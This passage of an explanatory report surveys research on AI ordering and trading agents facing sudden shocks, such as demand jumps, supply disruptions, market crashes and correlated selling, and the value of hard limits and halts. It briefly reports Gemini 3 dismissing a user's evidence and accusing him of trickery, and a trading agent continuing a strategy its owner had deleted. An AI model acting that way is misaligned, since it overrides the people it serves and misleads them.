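A spending limit worked much better. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, and the software rejected anything above it. For Qwen-3 4B, this cut the average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%. The limit stops an agent that overreacts from placing an enormous order that the rest of the chain then has to absorb, though it doesn't improve the agent's judgment. Operators can put similar hard limits on trading agents.

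The limit is hard to set without knowing what demand will be after the change. Customers in the 25-week game buy 184 cases, so the limit allows for twice that, or 368, if each case uses one unit of budget. An operator who expected demand to stay at 4 cases a week would have set the limit at 200. That would have just covered the actual jump to 8 a week, but a jump to 12 would have required 268 cases, and the limit would have left customers without beer.

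Further training reduced costs the most. The model played many simulated games, and the training reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than the same company's decisions in parallel games. All four companies shared one model, which learned from all their experience. After this training, no company ordered 100 or more cases. When each company instead trained a separate model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

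Demand in the training games was random, but its average stayed fixed within each game, at between 5 and 20 cases a week. The model was therefore never trained on a jump in average demand, and its good results on the standard path, where demand rises from 4 to 8 cases a week, are some evidence that the training carries over to a new situation. But this was the only path used to test it, and 8 cases a week is within the training range. The prompt also names the Beer Distribution Game, whose standard jump appears in many textbooks, so the model may have already learned to expect it. A fall in demand or a supplier's failure would be a harder test.

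### A single company facing a jump

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a single company, instead of a supply chain, that orders one product for 50 periods. In some versions average demand changes abruptly in period 16, and in others it stays the same. The paper compares Gemini 3 Flash with a standard ordering formula and with two combinations of them. The scores below give profit as a share of what the company would earn if it met all demand and never held leftover stock.

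| Who decides | Steady demand | Sudden rise | Sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Model alone | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Model forecasts, formula decides | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

With steady demand, the model did much worse than the formula, partly because it sometimes mistook random noise for a real shift. The three-day average in the shop example had the same problem with false alarms. Even after a sudden rise in demand, the model alone did worse than the formula. It helped most when it only forecast demand and left the arithmetic to the formula.

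The formula is a weak baseline when demand changes because it gives the first observation as much weight as the latest. A formula that averaged only the last ten periods would adapt faster, which might shrink or eliminate the model's advantage after a fall in demand.

The model was more useful when the formula could not represent what happened. In another version, a quarter of orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting the lost goods as on their way. The formula scored 0.15, while the model scored 0.35 alone and 0.39 with the formula's recommendation. Stronger models may also need less help. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.559 alone and 0.560 with the formula's advice on 60 of these problems.

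### A fire at the supplier's plant

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tests a supply failure. Four agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and its supplier for 12 periods, and customers buy about 12 units a period. In period 5, a fire destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods. Everyone hears about it at once. Unlike in the Beer Game, customers who can't get the product go elsewhere, and companies can't spend more cash than they have.

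Amar ran each model and two rule-based baselines on the same three demand seeds, with and without the fire. The "pass-through" rule orders exactly what the company's own customer ordered. The "base-stock" rule is a textbook formula that keeps stock at a target based on recent demand. The bullwhip ratio here divides the variance of each company's orders by the variance of final customers' demand, so amplification accumulates along the chain.

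| Player | Retailer: no fire / fire | Factory: no fire / fire | Supplier: no fire / fire | Share of decisions ordering nothing: no fire / fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through rule | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 6.6 | 0% / 6% |
| Base-stock rule | 5.8 / 7.1 | 33 / 101 | 41 / 120 | 17% / 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 / 24.7 | 65 / 154 | 130 / 179 | 47% / 39% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 / 8.0 | 11 / 54 | 52 / 110 | 15% / 19% |
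| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 / 12.1 | 17 / 99 | 13 / 85 | 60% / 52% |

All three models amplified demand even without a fire. DeepSeek and Luna did so largely by ordering in batches, running down their stock for a few periods and then placing a large order. One Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. The game doesn't reward batching, because it has no fixed charge per order.

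In these runs, the fire made upstream orders swing more for every model and for the base-stock rule, whose swings roughly tripled at the factory and supplier. Compared with the undisturbed condition, the factory's ratio rose about 2.4-fold for DeepSeek, fivefold for GLM and sixfold for Luna. GLM and Luna therefore seem to have reacted more strongly than the rule, although their orders were still no more erratic than the rule's.

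The pass-through rule made no adjustment for the fire and still filled every customer order. The three companies below the supplier start with a combined 72 units, about twice what customers buy in three periods, which was enough to fill orders until the plant reopened. The test is therefore better for detecting overreaction than for showing how agents would handle a shortage that reached customers.

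MANGO Arena is a pilot, and its three demand seeds turned out to be far too few. Amar repeated the Luna games with the same seeds, prompts and settings. With the fire, the supplier's ratio on one seed was 8 in the first round and 134 in the second. Luna's factory ratio was 64 without the fire and 60 with it in the first round, but 17 without it and 99 with it in the second. Some calls to the model failed in the first round's undisturbed games, and the software recorded them as orders of zero, but no calls failed in the games with the fire in either round.

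Two findings appeared again in the repeat games. DeepSeek and Luna both amplified demand more than the pass-through rule did, and DeepSeek amplified it more than the base-stock rule did at every company. Amar did not repeat the GLM games. The pilot cost less than $1 in model fees, so a version with a hundred seeds would be affordable.

### A typhoon warning that may be wrong

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tests how agents respond to warnings of a shock that may not happen. In its supply chain, goods travel from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, then to a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%, and on day 16 the port authority announces whether the port will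 close. An order takes four days to arrive, so the importer can build up stock before a closure only by ordering on day 11 or 12.

Each of four models ran the chain on ten demand paths, with and without the warnings. The port closed half the time in both conditions, so the comparison measures the effect of the warning. Joo and colleagues reused a model's earlier answer whenever an identical prompt came up, so paired runs matched until the first warning. This removed one source of the randomness that undermined the MANGO comparisons.

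The baseline rule adds the expected shortage to the importer's stock target. A three-day closure cuts off 12 units, so a warning that gives a 50% chance of closure adds 6 units to the target. When the updated storm forecast pointed towards the port, the GPT-6.1 Terra chain ordered 0.9 times as many extra units as the baseline chain. The ratio was 1.8 for GPT-6.2 Sol, 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 3.3 for Claude Opus 5.5.

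The next table shows how much the warning changed the chain's cost in each of the four possible outcomes. A minus sign means the warning saved money. The false-alarm and missed-alarm columns are calculated from the study's other averages.

| Chain | Update "towards", port closes (35%) | False alarm: "towards", port stays open (15%) | Update "away", port stays open (35%) | Missed alarm: "away", port closes (15%) | Average |
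|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rule | −25 | +26 | +20 | −28 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +10 | +29 | +28 | −5 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +6 | +57 | +43 | +5 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +68 | +63 | +55 | +62 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +204 | +161 | +144 | +156 | +169 |

The warning raised average costs by about 3% for Terra, 4% for Sol, 7% for Opus and 16% for Sonnet. With only ten demand paths, the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet did worse on every path. For Sonnet, a typhoon that closed the port without any warning added only 14 to the cost, far less than the warning did.

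False alarms were expensive because the agents had bought most of their extra stock after the first warning and couldn't cancel it. When the update said the storm was turning away, the baseline chain ordered 1.9 units less than normal, Terra ordered about its normal amount, and Sonnet still ordered 5.4 units more than normal. When the alarm was missed, the agents still held the stock from the first warning, and for Opus and Sonnet that stock cost more than it saved.

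Sonnet lost money even when the warning proved right, mainly because its wholesaler kept ordering from the importer before and during the closure, which drained the importer's stock. The importer was the one company that the closed port would cut off, and its unfilled orders tripled. Sonnet's agents also took little account of goods already on order, like the company in the example that orders 10 cases three times. During the closure, the Sonnet chain ordered 31 more units than it did in the same closure without a warning, while the other three chains ordered less.

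Joo and colleagues didn't test any remedy on the agents, but the differences between chains suggest some. The three models that lost less took more account of goods on the way and placed more of their extra orders on days 11 and 12, when these could still arrive in time. The best baseline rule added only half the expected shortage, and only at the importer. It saved a little on average over 1,000 demand paths, but when all four companies built up extra stock, the warning raised costs at every buffer size tested. An operator could therefore try a hard limit that allows the importer a few extra units and keeps the wholesaler and retailer at their normal orders. A simpler step, which Joo and colleagues propose as a follow-up, would be to show each agent a single total of its stock plus incoming goods, minus unfilled orders.

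The type of task may also matter. Joo and colleagues point to an earlier test in which models read hurricane forecasts for a port and often set the alert level too low. The models in that test made one judgment at a time, whereas an ordering agent decides again every day and can add to its order on each day of a warning.

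## Stock-trading agents in the 2020 crash and the 2022 bear market

Stock markets change regime often, and price records show when each change happened, almost to the day. In early 2020, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost a third of its value in 23 trading days, and it reached a new high by August. In 2022 it fell again, more slowly, as interest rates rose. Researchers can test as many models as they like on these episodes with a backtest, which replays old prices and lets a strategy trade as if they were live. The main flaw of a backtest is that a language model's training data may include how the episode ended.

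### What a model remembers about an old market

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this memory directly by asking models how a named stock had moved over a 20-day window, without giving them any data. For windows in 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, too small to distinguish from zero in that sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52 for 2022, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, scored 0.06.

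Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, therefore runs each period twice. The named run shows the agent the original names, dates, prices and headlines. The blind run replaces company names with codes and dates with day numbers, rescales every price to start at 100, and masks well-known people and products in the headlines. An agent may still recognize the period in a blind run. A fall of a third in five weeks is rare enough to identify 2020 by itself, and a headline about lockdowns would confirm it.

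Luna held more stock in both periods when it saw the names. As a result, its average return in 2020 rose from 0.9% to 14.4%, but in 2022 its six named runs lost 9.7% on average, while its six blind runs lost 3.7%. A model that used its memory of the bear market would have held less stock in 2022 when it could identify the year. The names also didn't improve Luna's 20-day forecasts. Luna could recall 2022 but apparently didn't use that memory when it traded, though a different prompt might lead it to.

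Backtests can also leak future information through news. Many match headlines to prices by calendar date, so an agent that trades at the 16:00 close can read a headline published at 16:05. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad earnings news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when each headline appeared only after its publication minute and trades took place at the next morning's opening price. rta-bench-1 uses the second method, which removes this leak but doesn't address what the model has memorized.

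Live trading avoids both problems. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran several agents for two months on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. But a live test can't be timed to include a crash or repeated under the same market conditions. Tesla's shares rose 47% during the test, and an agent the study highlights for its Tesla trading made 41%. That result is little evidence of how the agent would handle a fall.

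### How rta-bench-1 works

The agent starts with $100,000 and can hold up to ten of 56 large US stocks. It decides after every fifth trading day, and its orders go through at the next day's opening price, with realistic trading costs. It cannot borrow or bet on falling prices, and its cash earns interest at the rate on short-term government debt. The harness also labels the market "risk-on", "neutral", "uncertain" or "risk-off", so it partly recognizes regime changes for the agent. Each decision is a fresh call to the model with no notes from earlier weeks, so the agent can't keep following a plan it wrote earlier.

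Wang analyzed 91 runs of six models, including 48 blind runs. The models range from Llama 3.2 3B to mid-sized commercial ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives returns in percent, and its last two columns come from the blind runs.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | All 56 stocks, equal amounts | Trend-following rule | Six models' averages | Average share held in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
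| 2026 rally (to 11 November) | +12.1 | +11.4 | +19.0 | −0.6 to +8.1 | 57% |
| 2022 bear market | −18.6 | −12.4 | −5.9 | −8.4 to +1.4 | 44% |
| 2020 crash and rebound | +17.2 | +40.1 | +67.4 | +0.9 to +25.4 | 49% |

The trend-following rule buys and sells when moving averages of a stock's price cross. It made more than every agent in 2020 and 2026, but five of the six models did better than it in 2022.

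Differences between the models are mostly unreliable. Two runs of the same model in the same period that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, and the gap between the best and worst model in 2026 was 8.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 25.4% in 2020, the highest of any model, comes from a single blind run.

### Market exposure and alpha

A portfolio's market exposure, or beta, is how far it tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Someone with half their money in an index fund and half in cash has a beta of about 0.5. They lose about half as much as the market in a bad year and gain about half as much in a good one, without making a single decision. Alpha is the return left over after subtracting what exposure explains:

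return above cash = α + β × (market return above cash) + style effects + noise

The style effects account for a lean towards small companies, growth companies or recent winners. Any skill an agent has should show up in α.

Raw returns can make an agent's response to a bear market look better than it was. Luna's blind runs in 2022 lost 3.7% on average, 15 points less than the index, but they had little exposure to the market, with an average beta of 0.29. Their average alpha was −3.0% a year, which means they did slightly worse than expected for that exposure.

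None of the 91 runs had an alpha that was statistically different from zero. This is weak evidence about any single run, because a year of prices is so noisy that only an alpha of roughly 14% would have been statistically significant. The average alpha, −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, is stronger evidence that the agents had little or no skill.

The formula also assumes that beta stays constant through the year. An agent that sells before a crash and buys back at the bottom would therefore have a high alpha even if it picked stocks at random, and an agent that does the reverse would have a low alpha. The amount of stock an agent held from week to week is a better measure of whether it adapted.

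### Why the agents lost less in 2022

The agents' low losses in 2022 came from holding less stock. With 44% of their money spread evenly over the 56 stocks and the rest in cash, they would have lost about 5.5% before interest. Their blind runs lost 4.0% on average, and interest accounts for part of that small difference.

About three-quarters of this apparent adaptation to the bear market seems to have been caution that the agents also showed in good times. In the 2026 rally they held 57% in stocks. At that level they would have lost about 7.1% in 2022, which is 5.3 points less than the 12.4% loss on all 56 stocks. Their lower holdings in 2022 saved another 1.6 points. This estimate is rough because their holdings varied during the year.

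Claude Haiku 5.5 had the best result of 2022, a gain of 1.4%. It made four trades all year and had a beta of 0.01, so it was almost entirely in cash. This passivity worked because cash was the best thing to hold that year, but the same passivity bankrupted GPT-5.4's lending company in EnterpriseArena. In the 2026 rally, Haiku 5.5 gained only 2.4%.

### Selling in the crash and missing the rebound

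In 2020 the agents changed their behavior at the wrong times. On average, stocks made up 69% of their portfolios when the market peaked on 19 February and 14% when it bottomed out on 23 March. By the end of June the market had made up most of its losses, but the agents had raised their share in stocks only to 42%.

Whether selling in a crash pays depends on the price at which the seller buys back. Suppose an investor has $100, $69 of it in stocks, and the market falls by a third and then recovers fully. "Halfway" below means the midpoint between the peak and the low.

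| What the investor does | Value at the low | Value after full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Never trades | $77 | $100 |
| Cuts stocks to 14% halfway down, returns to 69% halfway up | $86 | $101 |
| Cuts stocks to 14% halfway down, returns to 42% halfway up | $86 | $96 |
| Cuts stocks to 14% at the low and leaves them there | $77 | $82 |

If two investors sell halfway through a market's fall and a third never trades, a test that ends at the low will rank both sellers above the third. By the time the market has recovered, a seller who bought back only part of their stocks will have fallen behind the investor who never traded. Similarly, the agents reacted quickly enough during the fall to limit their losses, but then waited too long to buy.

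That doesn't prove that selling was a mistake given what anyone knew in March 2020, since the same sales would have looked wise if the slump had lasted two years. But across all three periods, the stocks that agents sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early more generally.

Headlines didn't help the agents sell in time. Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 16.6% between the peak and the low when they could read the news and 15.9% when they couldn't, a difference well within chance. In Singh and colleagues' altered computer tasks, telling agents what had changed restored most of the performance they had lost. The two results are compatible because Singh's agents received an exact description of the change, while Wang's trading agents saw only headlines that named one of the benchmark's companies and weren't told that a pandemic was about to close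 much of the economy.

Timing mattered more when agents could bet on falling prices. In a separate study of three models trading nine stocks and index funds, such bets raised returns by 9.0 points in 2022. They lowered returns by 14.4 points in 2020 because the agents placed them after the crash.

### What a cash rule can and cannot do

Agents followed instructions about cash much better than they timed the market. Wang added rules to Luna's prompt and ran each version twice per period. One rule was to hold at least 30% cash whenever the harness labeled the market "uncertain" or "risk-off". This rule reduced the average share of the portfolio in stocks by 30 percentage points and the largest fall from a peak by 9 points, but had no measurable effect on returns.

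Wang gives results by year for rules that always keep a fixed share in cash, and for a package of four rules that also limits the size of each holding and sells a stock once it falls 8%. The figures are percentage-point changes in return. The 2026 column is calculated from the other averages.

| Rule in the prompt | 2022 | 2020 | 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep 30% in cash | +11.9 | −21.4 | −3.1 | −4.2 |
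| Always keep 50% in cash | +24.3 | −24.8 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Four risk rules together | +12.6 | −25.5 | −9.6 | −7.5 |

The cash rules helped in the bear market and hurt in the rebound, as holding less stock would for any investor. An operator who can't afford a large loss may accept lower gains for that protection, but the rules don't make the agent any better at detecting whether the market is rising or falling.

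The averages are also too noisy to rank the rules. In an earlier pilot with three models, the same four-rule package raised returns by 7.3 points, and in this study it lowered them by 7.5. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

### FINSABER's earlier results for good and bad years

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents FINSABER, an earlier backtest covering 2004 to 2024. FINSABER selects stocks from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later disappeared, whereas rta-bench-1 uses companies that are large today. It tests two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent. It labels a calendar year "bull" if the index gained at least 20%, "bear" if it lost at least 20%, and "sideways" otherwise.

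The results are Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above cash by how much that return fluctuates, so higher is better.

| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in good years and too aggressive in bad ones. rta-bench-1 reaches the same conclusion about good years, but the two studies seem to disagree about bad years, since Wang's agents lost less than the index in 2022. Neither study found a statistically significant alpha.

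Much of that disagreement comes from how performance is measured. Moving half a portfolio into cash halves both its losses and its fluctuations, which leaves the Sharpe ratio roughly unchanged. Holding less stock in a falling market therefore improves an agent's raw return but not its result in FINSABER, which uses the Sharpe ratio. The agents also differ. FinMem and FinAgent ran on older GPT-4o models and traded one stock at a time.

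FINSABER's categories are too coarse to show how agents respond to a sudden change. The S&P 500 lost at least 20% in only one calendar year of the test, 2008, so the bear-year results cover only that crisis. The loss in 2022 was just short of the threshold. The year 2020 counts as sideways because it ended with a gain of about 17%, even though it contained one of the fastest crashes on record. Each test also restarts every year, so an agent never carries a portfolio from a boom into a slump.

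FINSABER also casts doubt on the success of trend following in rta-bench-1. It tested two trend-following rules based on moving averages, and both had negative Sharpe ratios in all four of its stock selections. FinAgent did better than both in at least three. Much of the trend rule's 67.4% gain in 2020 in rta-bench-1 may have come from using a list of companies that went on to stay large, since a rule that holds rising stocks does well when most of them keep rising. The agents chose from the same list and still made far less, so they clearly missed an opportunity, though investors in 2020 could not have identified it so easily.

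### Sharp price moves in six months of live trading

Agents in use by customers show a different weakness. They don't reduce their bets when prices become more volatile. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of cryptocurrency agents that their own company ran between February and August 2026. The first group traded real money for 21 days. The second traded contracts that allow leverage (bets larger than the trader's own stake), mostly with simulated money at live prices. The study compares calm and volatile conditions but doesn't analyze a market-wide crash.

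The second group's median leverage was 5 in every sixth of trades from the calmest to the most volatile, where prices fluctuated 5.7 times as much. At that leverage, a 20% move in the wrong direction wipes out the stake. The typical hourly fluctuation in the calmest sixth was 0.31%. If hourly moves are independent, that is about 1.5% a day, compared with about 8.6% in the most volatile sixth. A 20% move would therefore be extraordinary in the calmest sixth but only 2.3 times the typical daily fluctuation in the most volatile. Keeping the risk constant would have required cutting leverage from 5 to about 0.9.

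The trading system closed 0.7% of positions in the calmest group because the stake was nearly gone, compared with 4.3% in the wildest. The median loss per position rose from 0.11% to 0.98% between the same two groups. The forced closures made up 3.2% of all positions but 74% of gross losses.

The models weren't solely responsible, because customers set a risk slider that largely determined leverage. Asking agents to work out how far the price could move before a forced closure didn't help. Agents that stated the figure had more forced closures (5.8% against 1.2%), probably because they tended to state it when making aggressive trades. Barton and colleagues calculated that a simple rule, closing every position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, would have improved results by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing the worst losses. The agents would still have lost money overall.

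In an extreme case of habit persistence, one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later. The real-money group also had a problem with agents acting alike. It produced thousands of bursts in which ten or more agents sold within ten minutes.

A stronger model may not fix these problems. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with three leading models, including Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions. The replay covered only seven days, so it can't show whether the models would differ in a crisis.

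### When a model does not believe the news

A trading agent could also fail because its model rejects true news of an event after its training cutoff, as chatbots have done. On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture. According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

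An old training cutoff only partly explained the error. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, after searching the web. It could have searched the first time, but its system apparently classified the model's existing knowledge as sufficient. Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it. Questions about sudden events are especially vulnerable to this kind of error because a true report looks more like a hoax the more surprising it is.

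Models have also rejected evidence they were given. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, the day before its release, it kept answering that the year was 2024. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that it dismissed the news articles and search screenshots he showed it and accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it had live internet access, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

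Stating the date in the prompt may correct outdated answers only when the model has already learned the newer facts. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied four open models that preferred an outdated fact even though they had also learned the newer one. Putting the date before the question recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of those cases. The blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case where the events were missing from the model's training data. Gemini 3's instructions gave the correct date, but the model treated it as part of an imagined future.

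No one seems to have documented a trading agent losing money in this way. An agent that sees prices fall every day has evidence that a chatbot lacks, and it can sell without believing the explanation. But replays of 2020 and 2022 can't test for the problem, because every model in rta-bench-1 has a training cutoff after both years. A sell-off in March 2026 came after the cutoffs of five of the six models, which makes it a better test, but Wang doesn't analyze it separately. The sell-off was also mild, since the index never fell more than 8.9% from a peak that year.

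## Many trading agents reacting to the same shock

In a backtest, an agent's trades don't move the price. That is a reasonable assumption for one small account, but not for thousands of accounts that use the same few models and read the same news. If many agents sell after bad news, they push the price down further than the news alone would have, and then have to trade in that worse market. Such accounts are becoming common. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers of the US broker Robinhood can choose between agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

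Simpler trading programs have already amplified a shock in this way. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when investors were nervous about European debt, one firm's program sold 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. Other firms' algorithms then sold too, and the Dow Jones index fell about 9%, mostly within minutes, before recovering much of the loss within half an hour. The futures market began to recover after its exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. The regulator Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" for the crash.

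Individual mistakes matter less in a large market if traders make different ones, because one trader's needless sale meets another's needless purchase. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show what happens if the mistakes are alike. They split each agent's order into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the true value, and a remainder. If the remainders of N agents have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

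(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second doesn't. In tests of seven models, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so the correlation ρ was about 0.5. The average remainder of a thousand independent agents would have a variance of 0.00002. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance would stay nearly 500 times larger than that, however many agents joined.

### Four phases of robustness

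FARSIGHT is a framework for rating how well a trading agent's design copes with market crashes and deliberate manipulation. It divides robustness to a crash into four phases. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) applies it to 15 published academic designs.

| Phase | What a robust agent does | Designs with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Detects warning signs, such as unusual volatility, before a crash | 5 of 15 |
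| Reaction | Stops risky orders at once, without waiting for the model | 3 of 15 |
| Containment of losses | Enforces loss limits and caps on the size of a position | 6 of 15 |
| Recovery | Follows a set procedure after a crash to return to stable trading | 7 of 15 |

No design earned full credit in any phase, and none of the papers describes a halt that works without waiting for the model. Such a halt matters because decisions can be slow. TradingAgents, the most popular of the 15 designs, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

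Seven of the designs have public code, and none of these releases enforces a loss limit outside the model. Some also lack protections that their papers describe. QuantAgent's release omits the risk-monitoring agent and stop-loss described in its paper. The release of FinMem, one of the agents in the FINSABER backtests, has its cautious mode switched off.

Commercial agents may be better protected than these ratings suggest. None of the seven releases can place a real order, so whoever connects one to a broker could add the missing limits. US and EU rules already require similar controls for conventional trading algorithms. A low rating also means only that the paper doesn't describe a control.

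### From model answers to a simulated market

To estimate the harm from the missing controls, Wang and Saxena first measured how three small commercial models trade. They prepared 108 market snapshots and showed each three times to Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each snapshot listed a stock's recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and the model replied with an order to buy, sell or hold. The price change over the last five minutes ranged from −6% to +6%. In half the snapshots the holding had lost 3%, and half included an unconfirmed report that regulators were investigating the company.

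The models reacted similarly to the report. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, almost always the whole holding. They differed much more when only the price had changed. After a 6% fall, DeepSeek sold a losing position in 89% of cases. Gemini sometimes sold losing positions and sometimes bought more of a stock that had dropped, while Luna never traded.

Wang and Saxena then used these frequencies to control hundreds of simulated agents. For example, if DeepSeek sold in eight of its nine answers to a given situation, a DeepSeek agent in that situation sells with 89% probability. Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, with turns staggered across agents.

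The simulated market has a single stock that is always worth $100. Other investors, called value traders, buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below $100. If someone sells steadily, the price therefore settles where the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

The largest shock in the study is a program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second. The formula predicts a fall of $9.17. Without any agents, the simulated price falls 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash.

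With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the same program causes a fall of 17.3%. As the price drops, agents with losses tend to sell everything in one order, which lowers the price further and makes the agents that decide next more likely to sell too. If the agents sold all 120,000 of their shares evenly over one four-minute cycle, they would sell 500 a second and add about $6 to the fall, for a total of roughly 15%. The simulator also makes the price more sensitive to orders when volatility is high, as happened in 2010. Without that feature, the fall is 13.4%.

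The agents' customers finished 6.9% behind investors who kept their shares. Faster agents would make things worse because they would pack their sales into less time. When the agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell 35.9%.

### Why halts and hard limits worked

Wang and Saxena also simulated a smaller selling program and a false report about the company, and compared several controls. The table gives the average deepest fall, in percent, with DeepSeek agents.

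| Market | False report | Smaller selling program | Large selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| 400 agents, exchange's pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| 400 agents, automatic halt | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| 400 agents, automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The exchange pauses trading under Limit Up-Limit Down, a rule that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The rule keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. Trading did not pause in any of 300 runs with the false report, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

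Suppose the price falls evenly from $100 to $92 in four minutes. By then the five-minute average has dropped to $96.80, which puts the lower edge of the band at $91.96, just below the price. If the price had dropped toward $92 within a few seconds, the edge would still have been near $95, and the rule would have stopped the fall there. In the large selling program, trading paused about twice per run, but the agents still deepened the fall.

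The automatic halt responds to much smaller price moves. It freezes the agents' orders for ten minutes if the price drops by more than three times its normal one-minute fluctuation within a minute. It works without a response from the model, so it can stop orders that slower agents have already decided to place.

A hard limit is a restriction enforced by software outside the model that the model cannot override, like the spending cap in the Beer Game experiments. Here the limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. DeepSeek sells on falling prices mainly when it has already lost money, so the loss limit usually stopped it before it sold. The loss limit worked less well after the false report, when agents sold before losing money. In 6% of those runs, the price still fell by at least 5%.

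The effect of a loss limit depends on how it works and how many agents use it. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss that sold an agent's shares at a 3% loss instead of freezing the agent. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half, because forced sales pushed other agents past their own 3% limits. Barton and colleagues had calculated that closing positions automatically after a 2% loss would have improved their cryptocurrency agents' results. Both findings can be right, since a stop-loss can protect one trader in a large market but cause a collapse if everyone uses the same one.

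Wang and Saxena tested whether freezing agents would trap their customers in a falling stock, using true bad news that permanently cut the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their customers did worse than if they had held on. With the halt and limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But the simulation lasts only an hour, and the value falls only once. In a long decline like that of 2022, an agent frozen after a 3% loss would keep its shares throughout the decline unless a person stepped in.

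The automatic halt also stopped trading during calm hours, on average 0.6 times per hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. Raising the threshold from three to five times the normal fluctuation reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5. This is the same trade-off between false alarms and late detection as in the shop that forecasts demand, but here a false alarm only stops trading for ten minutes.

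### How far the simulation carries over

The rise from 9.2% to 17.3% depends on the model. With 400 Gemini agents the fall was 10.8%, and with 400 Luna agents it was 9.2%, the same as with no agents. An equal mix of the three models gave 12.8%. Luna, which never sold because of falling prices alone, is the only one of the three from a company on Robinhood's menu. But when Wang and Saxena gave agents different investing styles, a fifth of the Luna agents followed price trends, and the fall deepened to 12.7%.

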